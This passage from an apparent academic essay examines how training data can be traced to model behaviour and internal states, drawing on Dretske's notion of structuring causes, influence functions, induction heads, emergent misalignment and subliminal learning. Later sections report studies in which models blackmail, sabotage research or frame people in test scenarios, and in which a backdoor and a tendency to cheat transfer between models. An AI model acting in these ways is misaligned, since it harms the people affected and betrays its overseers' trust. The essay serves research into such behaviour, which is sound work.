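Rege proves that replay and intervention can have opposite signs. The proof uses a *two-armed bandit*, a slot machine with two levers. The learner pulls arm 1 with probability p and arm 0 otherwise. It updates the logit of p, ln(p/(1 − p)), only when a pull is rewarded. The logit rises by η/p after a rewarded pull of arm 1 and falls by η/(1 − p) after a rewarded pull of arm 0, so less likely pulls change it more.

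The learner starts at p = 1/4, pulls arm 1 and gets a reward. With a step size η of (ln 3)/4, this first update moves the logit from −ln 3 to 0 and p to 1/2. Without it, the learner would enter the second round at p = 1/4. The measured behavior is the value of p after the second round. Arm 1 always gives a reward. The proof also requires arm 0 to give a reward almost always and the second step size to be above 1, so let arm 0's reward probability be 0.95 and the second step size be 2.

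| Second round | Probability with the first update | Probability without it | Final p with the first update | Final p without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Arm 0 pays | 0.475 | 0.7125 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Arm 0 doesn't pay | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With the first update, the final chance of arm 1, p, averages 0.512. If we remove that update under replay, which keeps the probabilities in the second column and changes only the final values, the average rises slightly to 0.516. If we remove it under intervention, which also changes the probabilities, the average falls by nearly half, to 0.275.

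The small rise under replay comes from the update rule. For a learner at 1/4, a pull of arm 1 is less likely and so has a larger effect, while a pull of arm 0 has a smaller one. If either arm pays, the altered learner therefore ends with a higher p than the original. But it is also only half as likely to pull arm 1 in the first place, and replay leaves this out. (Rege's informal explanation of the reversal is about a learner that gets no reward from a poor arm. In this bandit such a pull would change nothing, and the proof uses a rewarded one.)

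The difference between the two has an exact form. Let *influence* be the rate at which the average outcome changes as the experience's weight increases from 1. Then

influence under intervention = average influence under replay + Σ Q̇(c) F(c).

The sum runs over the possible continuations c. F(c) is the measured behavior at the end of c, and Q̇(c) is the rate at which the probability of c changes with the weight. In the bandit, the influence under replay is −0.012 and the sum is 0.258, so the influence under intervention is 0.246.

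The gap is large only when the steps are large. If the second step size is 0.1 instead of 2, the two influences are 0.245 and 0.272. Rege proves that for bandits of this kind, the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate if the learning rate is small enough and p stays away from 0 and 1.

### When recorded data are enough

Rege shows that, in general, we cannot work out the effect of intervention from information about replay, even if we know how probable every continuation was and how the altered learner would respond to each.

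The counterexample has two rounds. The first experience sets the learner's state θ to the weight of its update minus 1. In the actual run the weight is 1, so θ is 0. The second experience is either 1 or 0, and the final response equals it. The probability of a 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−γθ)), where γ describes how the environment reacts to the learner. In the actual run this probability is 0.5 for any γ. Replay shows no effect of the first experience, because the final response depends only on the recorded second one, and the replay information does not distinguish between values of γ. But removing the first update sets θ to −1, and the probability of a 1 then falls to 0.018 if γ is 4, rises to 0.982 if γ is −4, and stays at 0.5 if γ is 0.

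Recorded data do suffice if the learner's internal state affects later inputs and rewards only through its actions. One must also know the update rule and the probability of each action, and every future possible for the altered learner must have been possible for the original. One can then get the answer by reweighting the recorded futures by how much more or less likely the altered learner's actions would make them. The bandit meets these conditions. Without the first update, the learner pulls arm 1 half as often and arm 0 one and a half times as often. Reweighting the replay results by these factors gives 0.275, the correct answer under intervention.

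Reinforcement learning on a language model could also meet the conditions if the prompts come from a fixed list and the scores from a fixed reward model. It might not if new prompts come from people reacting to conversations that are missing from the log. The theorem also assumes that the whole distribution of futures is known, but a developer with one training run has recorded only one future.

### Experiments with reinforcement learning

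In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided the second route by studying one round of training at a time. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and updating the policy on that batch. Within a round the batch is a fixed dataset, so they could score its records with a version of TracIn.

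In a driving simulation, researchers looked for the records that most increased the probability of slowing down behind another vehicle. Early in training, these records came from almost any traffic, and in them slowing down had seemed to turn out well or another action badly. Later, they came mainly from situations where the car was close behind another one. The later stage is more like what Dretske's rat learned, which was to press when the light is on rather than just to press.

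Hu and colleagues also removed records with harmful scores and repeated the round, which improved the policy. They then filtered every round while training GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open language model, to write less toxic text. The filtered run overtook standard training in fewer than half as many rounds. Each filtered update changed what the model wrote next, so comparing whole runs combines filtering's direct effect on the updates with its indirect effect through later responses. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any single response. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning.

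*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies attribution to language-model training in a similar way, to catch faulty reasoning that a reward for the outcome would miss.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, followed both routes across rounds. They extended unrolled differentiation with a second term. If r is the effect of removing a record on the weights, each update in a later round changes it to

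r_new = (I − ηH) r_old − (η/B) Σ ∇ℓ(x) (∇log P(x) · r₀).

The first term carries the effect through the update, as before. The second sums over the B records x in the batch, where P(x) is the probability of collecting x and r₀ is the effect on the weights when the round began. In practice, Liu and colleagues replaced P(x) with the probability of the action given the situation, so their second term leaves out any change in the situations the learner reaches.

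They checked the estimates by removing records and retraining, and the altered learner collected new data afterward. For Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated walking tasks, they removed random groups of 4,096 records and computed linear datamodeling scores. For FrozenLake, a simple grid game, they removed single records and computed ordinary correlations.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
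|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 | 0.538 |
| First route only | 0.191 | 0.218 | 0.461 |
| Both routes | 0.192 | 0.218 | 0.687 |

The second route made no visible difference in the walking tasks but seems to have mattered in FrozenLake, where the learning rate was 50 times higher. That fits Rege's result about small steps, although the first two FrozenLake figures have standard errors of about 0.16. The tests covered only two rounds, which gave the learners little time to diverge. The walking-task scores are also weak evidence that the second route is unimportant there, because scores near 0.2 leave most of what happened unpredicted.

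Liu and colleagues then used the simpler version to filter data for GPT-Neo 2.7B. Within each window of up to two rounds, they removed harmful responses and replayed training on the other recorded ones. The altered model wrote new responses only after this retraining, for use in the next window. The model reached low toxicity more than three times as fast as with the standard procedure.

### Which counterfactual matches a structuring cause?

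Suppose the rat's first rewarded press is followed by 99 more, which would be enough on their own to form the habit. Under replay, the first press made almost no difference to the habit, because the rat still has the other 99 trials. Under intervention, the habit may have depended on the first press, since without it the rat might hardly have pressed the lever again.

This is a strong reason to prefer intervention over replay. A structuring cause is an earlier event that made the system respond as it does, and it can do this by causing other events. Replay holds those other events fixed, so it blocks one of the ways the first press had its effect. The argument that fixed weights make training data irrelevant has the same flaw, because it counts only direct causes.

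The case for replay is that a historical explanation should describe what happened. Lockery and Stich observe that one of two identical twin rats may press the lever in the light while the other does nothing, and that tracing every neural step from the light to the movement would not explain this difference. The explanation requires the rat's history, which includes the 99 later trials. Intervention replaces those trials with an average over futures that mostly never happened. Replay also separates experiences that shaped the link from those that only created the opportunity for it to form. A neighbor who recommends an electrician affects how a thermostat is wired, but the electrician connects the wires. Likewise, the later trials may explain the link between the light and the pressing better than the first one does, especially if the link has to form because of what an internal state indicates.

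Intervention is the better test of whether an experience was a structuring cause, because it includes everything the experience led to, while replay is better for measuring how much of the effect was direct. A developer needs the test that matches the planned repair. Deleting a faulty response and repeating the updates on the rest of the log produces the replay result, while going back to the point before that response and letting the model generate new data produces the intervention result.

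Intervention averages over possible futures, so it still supports only a general claim about what tends to follow. A claim about one run also requires knowing that run's random draws. Suppose the bandit learner pulls arm 1 whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below p, and that it pulled arm 1 in the second round, when p was 0.5. If the number was below 0.25, the learner would have pulled arm 1 even without the first update, and would have ended at 0.999 instead of 0.982. If the number was between 0.25 and 0.5, the learner would have pulled arm 0 without that update and most likely ended at 0.023. A developer who saved the random numbers can tell which would have happened, but one who has only a log of pulls and rewards can't.

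## Can training examples be traced to the internal states that control a response?

A single number controls the bandit learner's choices, but a language model has many internal states between the prompt and the answer. A Dretskean explanation is about how one of these states, C, came to cause the output, M. A score for a document's effect on the output therefore leaves out C.

Two training examples can get the same attribution score for a model's output even though only one of them changes how an internal state affects that output. Suppose the internal state is c = wx and the output is y = uc, with both weights starting at 1. One training example doubles w, and another doubles u. Either change alone doubles the output for every input, so the two examples get the same score if the measured behavior is y. But doubling w makes the state respond more strongly to the input, and only doubling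 u makes the output respond more strongly to the state.

### Attribution to one attention head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted influence functions to single components of a network. They replaced the measured behavior with a *probe* f, a number for how well the component performs its function, and they used only the component's own weights θ_c:

score of z = −∇f(θ_c)ᵀ H_c⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ_c)

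H_c is the Hessian for those weights, approximated with EK-FAC. A positive score means giving z more weight in training would strengthen the component.

They applied the method mainly to *induction heads*. An attention head is a component that, at each token, assigns weights to the earlier tokens and passes on information from those with the highest weights. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text mentions Zorald Pfaff and later says "Zorald" again, the head gives a high weight to the token that followed the earlier "Zorald" and raises the probability of "Pfaff". It relies on a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the next one.

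The probe for induction heads used repeated blocks of random tokens, so the model couldn't rely on memorized phrases. Whenever a token recurred, Chen and colleagues calculated how much the head directly raised the logit of the token that had followed it the previous time. This comes close to measuring Dretske's link from C to M. Their probe for previous-token heads measured only how much the head attended to the preceding token, and not the head's effect on the output.

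### Removing and repeating text

The experiments used four models with 14 to 160 million weights from Pythia, a family whose developers published the training data and its order. The models were small enough for the team to repeat part of pre-training. In the smallest, the induction head developed between about steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the team scored all 1,024,000 text sequences from that period. They then repeated the training with the same settings and random seeds, but either ignored the gradients of the highest-scoring sequences or inserted extra copies of them. The sequences they ignored or copied made up at most about a tenth of those scored.

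The head's *prefix-matching score* measures its development as the average attention it gives to the correct earlier token in repeated text. Ignoring the chosen sequences during training delayed or weakened the rise in this score, and adding extra copies of them accelerated it. Ignoring or copying the same number of random sequences had little effect. A stricter control for the extra copies accounted for repeated pairs and triples of tokens, entropy and source type. It was also less effective than copying the chosen sequences, so the method does more than find text with many repetitions.

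Many of the highest-scoring sequences would look like garbage to a reader, including XML files with long encoded strings, LaTeX, program code, database rows and the letters "Aczg" repeated many times. To test whether their structure was what mattered, the team had another language model extract templates from the top 2,000 sequences and write programs that generated new text from them. Inserting this text raised the head's score at the end of the period by 10 to 16 percent in the four models. The new text shared the structure of the old sequences but not their content, so this result supports an explanation based on a pattern in the data.

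### When the head formed and that it formed

Chen and colleagues conclude that the head's formation depends on the training data as a whole and that the high-scoring sequences mainly affect how fast it happens. The altered runs eventually reached scores similar to those of the unaltered ones. In the smallest model, the head continued to develop while the team ignored a random 95 percent of the sequences for part of the period. The team also describes the chosen sequences as necessary for the head's development, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

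Whether the sequences made a difference therefore depends on when one measures the head. They clearly affected its score halfway through the period but had little or no effect on its eventual score. They help to explain when the head formed, but not why the model has one at all. Someone who asks why a finished model repeats an unfamiliar name usually wants to know why the model has such a head.

Tracing an internal state to a pattern in the training data requires weakening that pattern throughout the data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did this with a model of 3 million weights. They estimated how sensitive each attention head was to each token in the training text, and found that one main pattern of sensitivity corresponded to tokens that continue a repeated sequence. They then trained new models, four per setting, with the loss on these tokens multiplied by zero, one, two or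 four. At zero, almost no induction heads formed. Higher settings made the heads form sooner and match more strongly. Models at the highest setting often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

The same approach works in a larger model. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1 billion weights and ignored the loss on every token that continued an earlier repetition, which was 31.7 percent of all tokens. Only 1 of its 128 attention heads ever scored above 0.8 for prefix matching, compared with 12 in an ordinary model. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7 percent of the time, compared with 13.3 percent for the altered model. A control model, trained without the loss on an equal number of random tokens, scored 93.5 percent, so the amount of lost training signal can't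 explain the difference.

In both studies, the repeated text stayed in the input, and the researchers removed only the weight updates that came from predicting it. Repetition in the input was therefore not enough to produce ordinary induction heads, and copying also had to lower the loss.

The data may not explain why a particular head took on this function. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into the same model at its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that matched best were also among the top five in the trained model. The starting weights may therefore have helped determine which heads became induction heads.

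### Copying and learning from context

*In-context learning* is a model's ability to use information or examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Chen and colleagues measured it by subtracting the average loss on the first 50 tokens of a text from the loss on the 500th. A lower result means the model benefits more from a long context. This measure improved when they added copies of the high-scoring sequences and worsened when they ignored those sequences, and the induction head changed along with it. They present this as causal evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning, but accept that something else may have affected both.

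A more basic limitation is that copying accounts for much of the measure. Şahin and colleagues studied a very similar measure and found that it rose suddenly in the ordinary model but not in the altered one. When they used only tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden rise disappeared and the two models did about equally well.

Chen and colleagues also gave both models 34 tasks that require the model to work out an answer, such as "Cairo" for Egypt after examples of other countries and their capitals. The altered model averaged 19.5 percent and the ordinary one 20.6 percent. When none of the examples contained the right answer, the altered model scored higher, at 22.1 percent against 15.1 percent. So they have good evidence that their chosen sequences affect copying, but not that the sequences affect in-context learning in general.

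### Directions instead of single answers

An internal state need not belong to one component. A trait such as sycophancy may correspond to a *direction*, a pattern of activation across a whole layer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, score training examples for their effect on such a direction v. Their measured behavior is

f(θ) = v · a(x; θ),

where a is the list of activations at one layer when the model processes the text x. The rest of the influence formula stays the same.

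Concept Influence is meant to avoid a common fault of influence scores for single answers, which tend to be high for training examples that share incidental words with the answer. In one case, a model recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions picked out training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil", picked out examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

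To check the rankings, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four data sets used to study emergent misalignment. The sets contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school math problems, each mixed with an equal number of good answers. The team removed the examples that a method ranked highest or lowest, retrained the models, and had another language model grade their answers for evil from 0 to 100. On all four sets, Concept Influence was better than ordinary influence functions at finding the examples that made Qwen's answers evil. Fine-tuning on the full insecure-code set gave a score of about 1, while using only the most influential examples gave about 10.

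Concept Influence is no faster than an ordinary influence function. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161, and both figures exclude the work of estimating the inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues derive faster methods by replacing parts of the formula with the identity matrix and simplifying what is left:

- *Projection difference* compares how strongly the training answer and the model's own answer to the same question activate the direction. It took 142 seconds.
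- *Vector filter* uses only the activation for the training answer. It took 57 seconds.

These approximations work well if the training examples resemble the conduct in question. On OpenAssistant, a large set of conversations written by people, the vector filter gave the best results. Fine-tuning on the 5 percent of the data it rated safest produced a model that followed instructions as well as one fine-tuned on all the data, with an evil score of 0.8 instead of about 2.3. But on the mathematics problems, the filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, presumably because a wrong calculation doesn't look malicious. The filter also needs only the model from before fine-tuning, so its scores are predictions of an example's effect, not measurements of it.

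Even the full method leaves out part of a Dretskean explanation. The direction in Qwen is at layer 20 of 28, and the activations there depend only on the weights up to that layer. Since EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, the score leaves out any effect an example had on the later weights, which connect the direction to the output. In the model y = uwx, the score would pick out the example that doubled w but not the one that doubled u. Retraining doesn't fill this gap, because the team graded the new models' answers. This confirms that the examples affected the model's behavior, but they could have done so without involving the direction.

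### From misaligned conduct to pre-training text

The directions and features behind misaligned behavior seem to exist before fine-tuning, so they must come from pre-training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what kind of text these features come from. They fine-tuned four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on either sound or subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security. Then they looked for features that were more active after training on the harmful advice and chose 126 candidates by hand.

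Strengthening 25 of these features caused misalignment in models trained on sound advice. The most effective was a feature of Gemma 3 27B that responds to attempts to switch an assistant into an "evil" mode. Strengthening it made 62 percent of the answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on harmful advice made at most 35 percent misaligned. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had this effect in the three models where the team tested it.

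Next, they ran a million web documents through the models and ranked them by how strongly they activated 23 of the features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic political blogs. To see whether such text could cause misalignment, the team turned documents into pairs of prompts and answers. In one version the answer was the original text with only web clutter removed. In another, a language model wrote a new exchange on the same theme. For Gemma 3 27B, using documents chosen with the "evil" feature, the results were as follows:

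| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 35.0% |
| Chosen documents in their original wording | 4.6% |
| New exchanges based on the chosen documents | 10.4% |
| New exchanges based on random documents | 4.0% |

The original wording also made about a third of the answers incoherent. The theme contributes, since exchanges based on random documents had less effect. But the theme was not enough without either a conversational format or some property of model-written text, and the experiment can't separate these two. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant.

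These experiments don't establish which documents produced the features. A document can strongly activate a feature without having helped to form it, just as burnt toast can set off a smoke alarm without having played any part in making it. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking is correlational. They also had to use a public collection of web text in place of the models' unpublished data, and they lacked the resources to change the pre-training itself.

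A partial test may be practical. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for personas in OLMo 3 within the first 0.22 percent of its pre-training, although the directions continued to change afterward. OLMo's training data are public, so researchers could repeat this early stage without stories about villains and see whether the same directions appear. If they didn't, the stories would at least explain why the directions appeared so early. Later text might still produce them, just as the remaining text eventually produced induction heads in the Pythia models.

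### Is the chosen component in control?

All of these methods require researchers to choose an internal state before they score training examples. If a different state controls the response, the scores may be accurate for the chosen state but support the wrong explanation of the response.

Attention patterns alone are poor evidence of control. In the model that Şahin and colleagues trained without a reward for copying, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the right token less likely. Chen and colleagues therefore also disabled their induction head and measured how far the logit of the right token fell. In the smallest Pythia model, this effect and the prefix-matching score developed together, which is good evidence that the head helps control copying.

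An induction head need not be the only component that controls copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested small open models and found that disabling the strongest induction head impaired copying in some of them. Disabling the multilayer perceptron in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that other heads copy whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Which heads control a response may therefore depend on whether we are explaining its exact wording or its meaning.

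Components can also take over from each other. When Chen and colleagues altered the data for the model with 160 million weights, some induction heads became weaker while others became stronger. A document could therefore have a large effect on one head but hardly any on the model's ability to copy. In the smallest model, sequences chosen for one induction head also affected the others. Such sequences are better evidence about why the model copies than about why a particular head does the copying. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) learns a set of rules over many features instead of choosing a single component, and scores examples by their effect on those rules. Researchers would still have to show that the model's behavior depends on the features as the rules describe.

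Strengthening a feature shows what it can do, which may differ from what it normally does. Vetter and colleagues suppressed the features in Qwen and Gemma 2 that were best at making a sound model misaligned, but this did not reliably correct models that harmful advice had misaligned. Those models' misalignment must have depended at least partly on other states. Another Gemma 2 feature is a better candidate for such a state, because suppressing it reduced misaligned answers to about 1 percent.

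Combining the two kinds of intervention would give a more direct test. Researchers could train one model with the chosen examples and one without them, compare their responses, then disable the chosen state in both models and compare again. If the examples affected the response only through that state, the difference between the models should disappear. Chen and colleagues came close to this test in the smallest Pythia model, where they measured the effect of disabling the head in both altered and unaltered training runs. The effect was larger in runs with extra copies of the chosen sequences and smaller in runs that excluded them, so at least part of the sequences' influence on copying went through that head. Researchers could similarly suppress the "evil" direction in models fine-tuned with and without the most influential examples and check whether their answers still differ.

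## Can the methods show that a state gained control because of what it indicates?

Dretske's most distinctive claim is that an internal state gains control over a response *because of* what it indicates. Showing that certain training examples gave the state this control doesn't establish that claim. A state usually indicates several things at once, and attribution scores can't show which of these mattered, because each score applies to a whole training example, not to one of its properties.

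Suppose a model reads inspection notes about machine parts and predicts which parts are faulty. Each note gives the color of the part's tag and the factory that made it. In 500 notes the tag is blue and the factory is the northern one, and 450 of these parts are faulty. In the other 500 the tag is white and the factory is the southern one, and only 50 parts are faulty. One internal state, c, is +1 for a blue tag and −1 for a white one. Another, d, is +1 for the northern factory and −1 for the southern. The prediction is

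y = uc + vd,

and the label t is +1 for a faulty part and −1 for a sound one. With the loss ½(y − t)², a training step adds η(t − y)c to u and η(t − y)d to v. Since c and d are equal in every note, u and v grow together, from zero to 0.4 each. The trained model's prediction for a blue-tagged northern part is 0.8.

Of the 1,000 notes, 900 fit the pattern and 100 don't. Removing one of the 900 and retraining lowers this prediction by 0.0002, while removing one of the 100 raises it by 0.0018. So even exact leave-one-out effects only separate notes that fit the pattern from notes that don't, and the pattern is as much about factories as about tags.

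### Twin data sets

To find out whether the color or the factory matters, an experimenter has to break the coincidence between them. The experimenter can write 1,000 notes, with 250 for each combination of color and factory, and use them in two training sets with different labels. The labels follow the tag 90 percent of the time in the first set and the factory 90 percent of the time in the second.

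| Notes (250 of each) | Faulty parts if labels follow the tag | Faulty parts if labels follow the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Blue tag, northern factory | 225 | 225 |
| Blue tag, southern factory | 225 | 25 |
| White tag, northern factory | 25 | 225 |
| White tag, southern factory | 25 | 25 |

The two sets have the same wording, format, word frequencies and number of faulty parts, and each has one cue that is right 90 percent of the time. The state c indicates a blue tag in both sets. It also indicates a fault in the first set only, in the loose sense that the two are strongly correlated.

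Training on the first set gives u = 0.8 and v = 0, and training on the second gives u = 0 and v = 0.8. In both cases, u equals the average of ct over the notes, which measures how well the state matches the label. In this example, what a state indicates during training determines how much control it gains.

The experimenter would then check three things in the finished models:

- **The state.** Does c still distinguish blue tags from white ones in both models?
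- **Its control.** Changing c from +1 to −1, with everything else fixed, lowers the prediction by 1.6 in the first model and by nothing in the second.
- **The response.** For a blue-tagged southern part, the first model predicts 0.8 and the second −0.8.

If all three come out this way in repeated runs, c gained control in the first model because a blue tag predicted a fault. The two histories differ only in how the experimenter paired notes with labels.

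This answer doesn't necessarily apply to the original notes. Color and factory were perfectly correlated there, so every update would have been the same whichever of them mattered. There may be no fact about which of the two things c indicated gave it control. Correlations in real text are rarely perfect, though, and with enough training even a few notes about blue-tagged southern parts would have made u and v differ.

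Influence functions can't replace retraining here, because the first set and its twin differ in at least 400 of the 1,000 labels. Attribution is more useful earlier, when researchers need to guess which pattern to vary. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, for example, Chen and colleagues extracted templates from high-scoring text.

### When training changes the state

In the example, training changes only the links from the states to the output, but in a real network it also changes the states. Hermann (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used artificial data sets to control which input features were relevant to the task. Training strengthened the relevant features inside the network and partly suppressed the irrelevant ones. A network trained on the second set of notes might therefore stop distinguishing tag colors at all. State c would then no longer exist, so we could learn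 little about the link from c to the output by finding that c did not control the output.

One remedy is to start both runs from the same pre-trained network, choose a state that already indicates tag color, and freeze all the weights up to that state. This setup is also closer to the case of Dretske's rat, whose nervous system registered the light before the light was connected with the lever.

Hermann also found that a feature that is easy to detect but only weakly predictive can suppress one that predicts better but is harder to detect. A state might therefore fail to gain control even though it indicates something useful. To guard against this, experimenters should choose cues that are about equally easy to detect. They should also repeat the experiment with white tags as the sign of a fault, in case the pre-trained network already associates blue with something.

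*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes an earlier version of the twin design. Every example in a control data set has the same value for a linguistic property, such as the tense of the sentence, so the property can't help a model choose the right label. After training, a *probe* (a small classifier that reads a network's activations) tests whether the model has encoded the property anyway. The probe is a good check for the state, but its success doesn't show that the state controls anything. Unlike re-pairing the labels, holding a property constant also changes how often certain words and forms occur.

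### Word pairs and facts

Published experiments on language models vary some property of the data, but none of those below satisfies every part of this design. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) covers 32 models. For a statement such as "Dallas is in Texas", it examines how often the training text contains the exact statement, how often "Texas" occurs with "is in", and how often "Texas" occurs with "Dallas". It concludes that all three frequencies affect the answers of BERT-like models.

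If so, the states behind some answers may have gained control because they occurred alongside a pair of words, whether or not the text stated the fact. But the study estimated these effects from existing data instead of altering the data and retraining the model. The estimates depend on an assumed causal diagram, which may need refinement, according to the paper. They also don't identify an internal state.

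Two data sets could separate the effect of what a sentence states from the effect of which names appear together in it. One would contain many sentences like "Orvale is in Tessen, not in Brack", about invented towns and countries. The other would have "Orvale is in Brack, not in Tessen" instead. Each pair of names would appear together equally often in both sets, so if models trained on them placed Orvale in different countries, the frequency of the pairs couldn't be the reason. The experimenter would also need to vary the order of the names, or the models might learn to answer with whichever country comes first.

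### Control without a useful indication

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any continuation that contains something other than numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest without the instruction. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names cats unusually often.

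Tracing the preference back to the numbers would not explain it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that even correctly tracing the behavior to the data would not show how the two are related.

Nief and colleagues found part of the connection. Their students learned through *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on a setting called its rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, using a system prompt that named the model either as Qwen or as ChatGPT. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. At rank 32, the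 students did so at these rates:

| Prompt during fine-tuning | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |

For student models that had learned to prefer cats or eagles, switching on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" reproduced most of the effect, while switching it on everywhere else produced very little. When the researchers copied activations from a student into the original model, it showed the preference too.

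So the data made a difference to the response, in the student's own history, by changing internal states that control it. But the requirement of indication fails. No training example mentioned a wolf, so no state could have lowered the loss by indicating wolves. The system prompt was the same in every training example, so it couldn't help the student predict which numbers came next, yet the new preference came to depend on it. The prompt therefore resembles an uninformative cue that gains control anyway, which a twin data set should be able to detect.

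One hypothesis about how this happens, discussed by Nief and colleagues, is that promoting one token in a network unavoidably promotes certain unrelated ones. A change that favors "wolf" might then also favor the teacher's numbers. Training would reinforce the change for its effect on the numbers, and the preference for wolves would be a side effect. Similarly, in Dretske's example of a soprano whose singing breaks a glass, the meaning of her words plays no part in breaking it.

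The change extends beyond what the student writes. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student to encode the text prompts of an image generator, which then drew the student's animal more often. Much of the shift in the image representations came from a constant component of the student's change. A component can't indicate anything about the prompt to the extent that it is the same for every prompt.

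Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. Cloud and colleagues found that it required the teacher and the student to share a base model. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different starting weights and different training text. Transfer worked in both directions between Pythia models with 160 and 410 million weights, which can't have started from the same weights because their layers differ in number and size. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a tendency to cheat on tasks, a backdoor, better letter counting, and an ability to predict the outputs of a small random network, though success depended on the exact setup. These results make subliminal learning harder to dismiss as a curiosity, but they don't show that any state in the student gained control because of what it indicated.

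### The same action with different reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying what training examples mean. They mainly tested two of Anthropic's models, using fictional situations that tempt an AI to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things 22 percent of the time.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This reduced the rate only to 15 percent. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about honesty, rules and human authority, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still resisted every time, but it often explained why. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3 percent. Some of the comparisons gave similar results when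 every data set had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain the difference.

In another data set, a person faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked about as well as training on 85 million tokens of the situations that resembled the test, so the advice can't have worked by resembling the test. As the last step in preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to agree better with Anthropic's *constitution*, a statement of how its models should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

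This goes beyond a ranking because it compares kinds of example that differ in a property the researchers chose. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. But answers that give reasons also use different words, and may differ in length and tone. The researchers also measured only conduct, so the experiments don't show which internal state gained control. Format can also matter, since models learned more facts about the constitution from documents than from conversations containing the same information.

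Researchers could train a second model on a twin data set that keeps the actions and the reasons but attaches each reason to the wrong case. A refusal to falsify records might then come with an explanation of why one shouldn't read private messages. The vocabulary, the format and the proportion of moral language would stay the same. If the mismatched reasons worked as well as the matched ones, moral language would be enough to produce the effect. If they worked much worse, researchers would have grounds to look for a state that indicates, for example, that an action would deceive someone, and to test whether that state controls the refusals in only one of the two models.

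### Is it content that explains?

Dretske wanted the *content* of a state to explain behavior. Several philosophers deny that such an experiment would vindicate him, even if it clearly showed that a state had gained control because of what it indicated.

Ludwig objects that Dretske's account gets the timing wrong. On that account, an internal state C represents a condition F only after C has gained control of some movement M because it indicated F. By then C already causes M, so C's representing F comes too late to explain why. The earlier indication explains that. Ludwig also substitutes Dretske's definition into the explanation. "C causes M because C represents F" becomes "C causes M because C causes some movement because it indicated F". But the fact that something has a certain explanation doesn't explain it. Dretske could avoid this by saying that C represents whatever it used to indicate,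 but then almost everything would have content, since almost anything that has existed for a while has indicated something.

Dretske replied at a 1991 conference that a state's content points to the property that was causally responsible. Ludwig asks why we shouldn't mention that property directly. One answer is that we often don't know a system's history, and someone who learns that a state represents blue tags can infer something about the system's training. This makes content useful in explanations, but it doesn't make it a cause. The twin experiment can't settle this dispute, because it varies only past indication, which both sides agree explains the link.

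Hofmann and Schulte (2014) argue in *The structuring causes of behavior* that Dretske's account requires much finer distinctions between meanings than seem plausible. Even with those distinctions, they argue, the information a state carried would be a better candidate for the structuring cause than its meaning. They ultimately reject information too, and conclude that the real structuring causes are facts of *co-instantiation*, meaning that the state and the condition actually occurred together.

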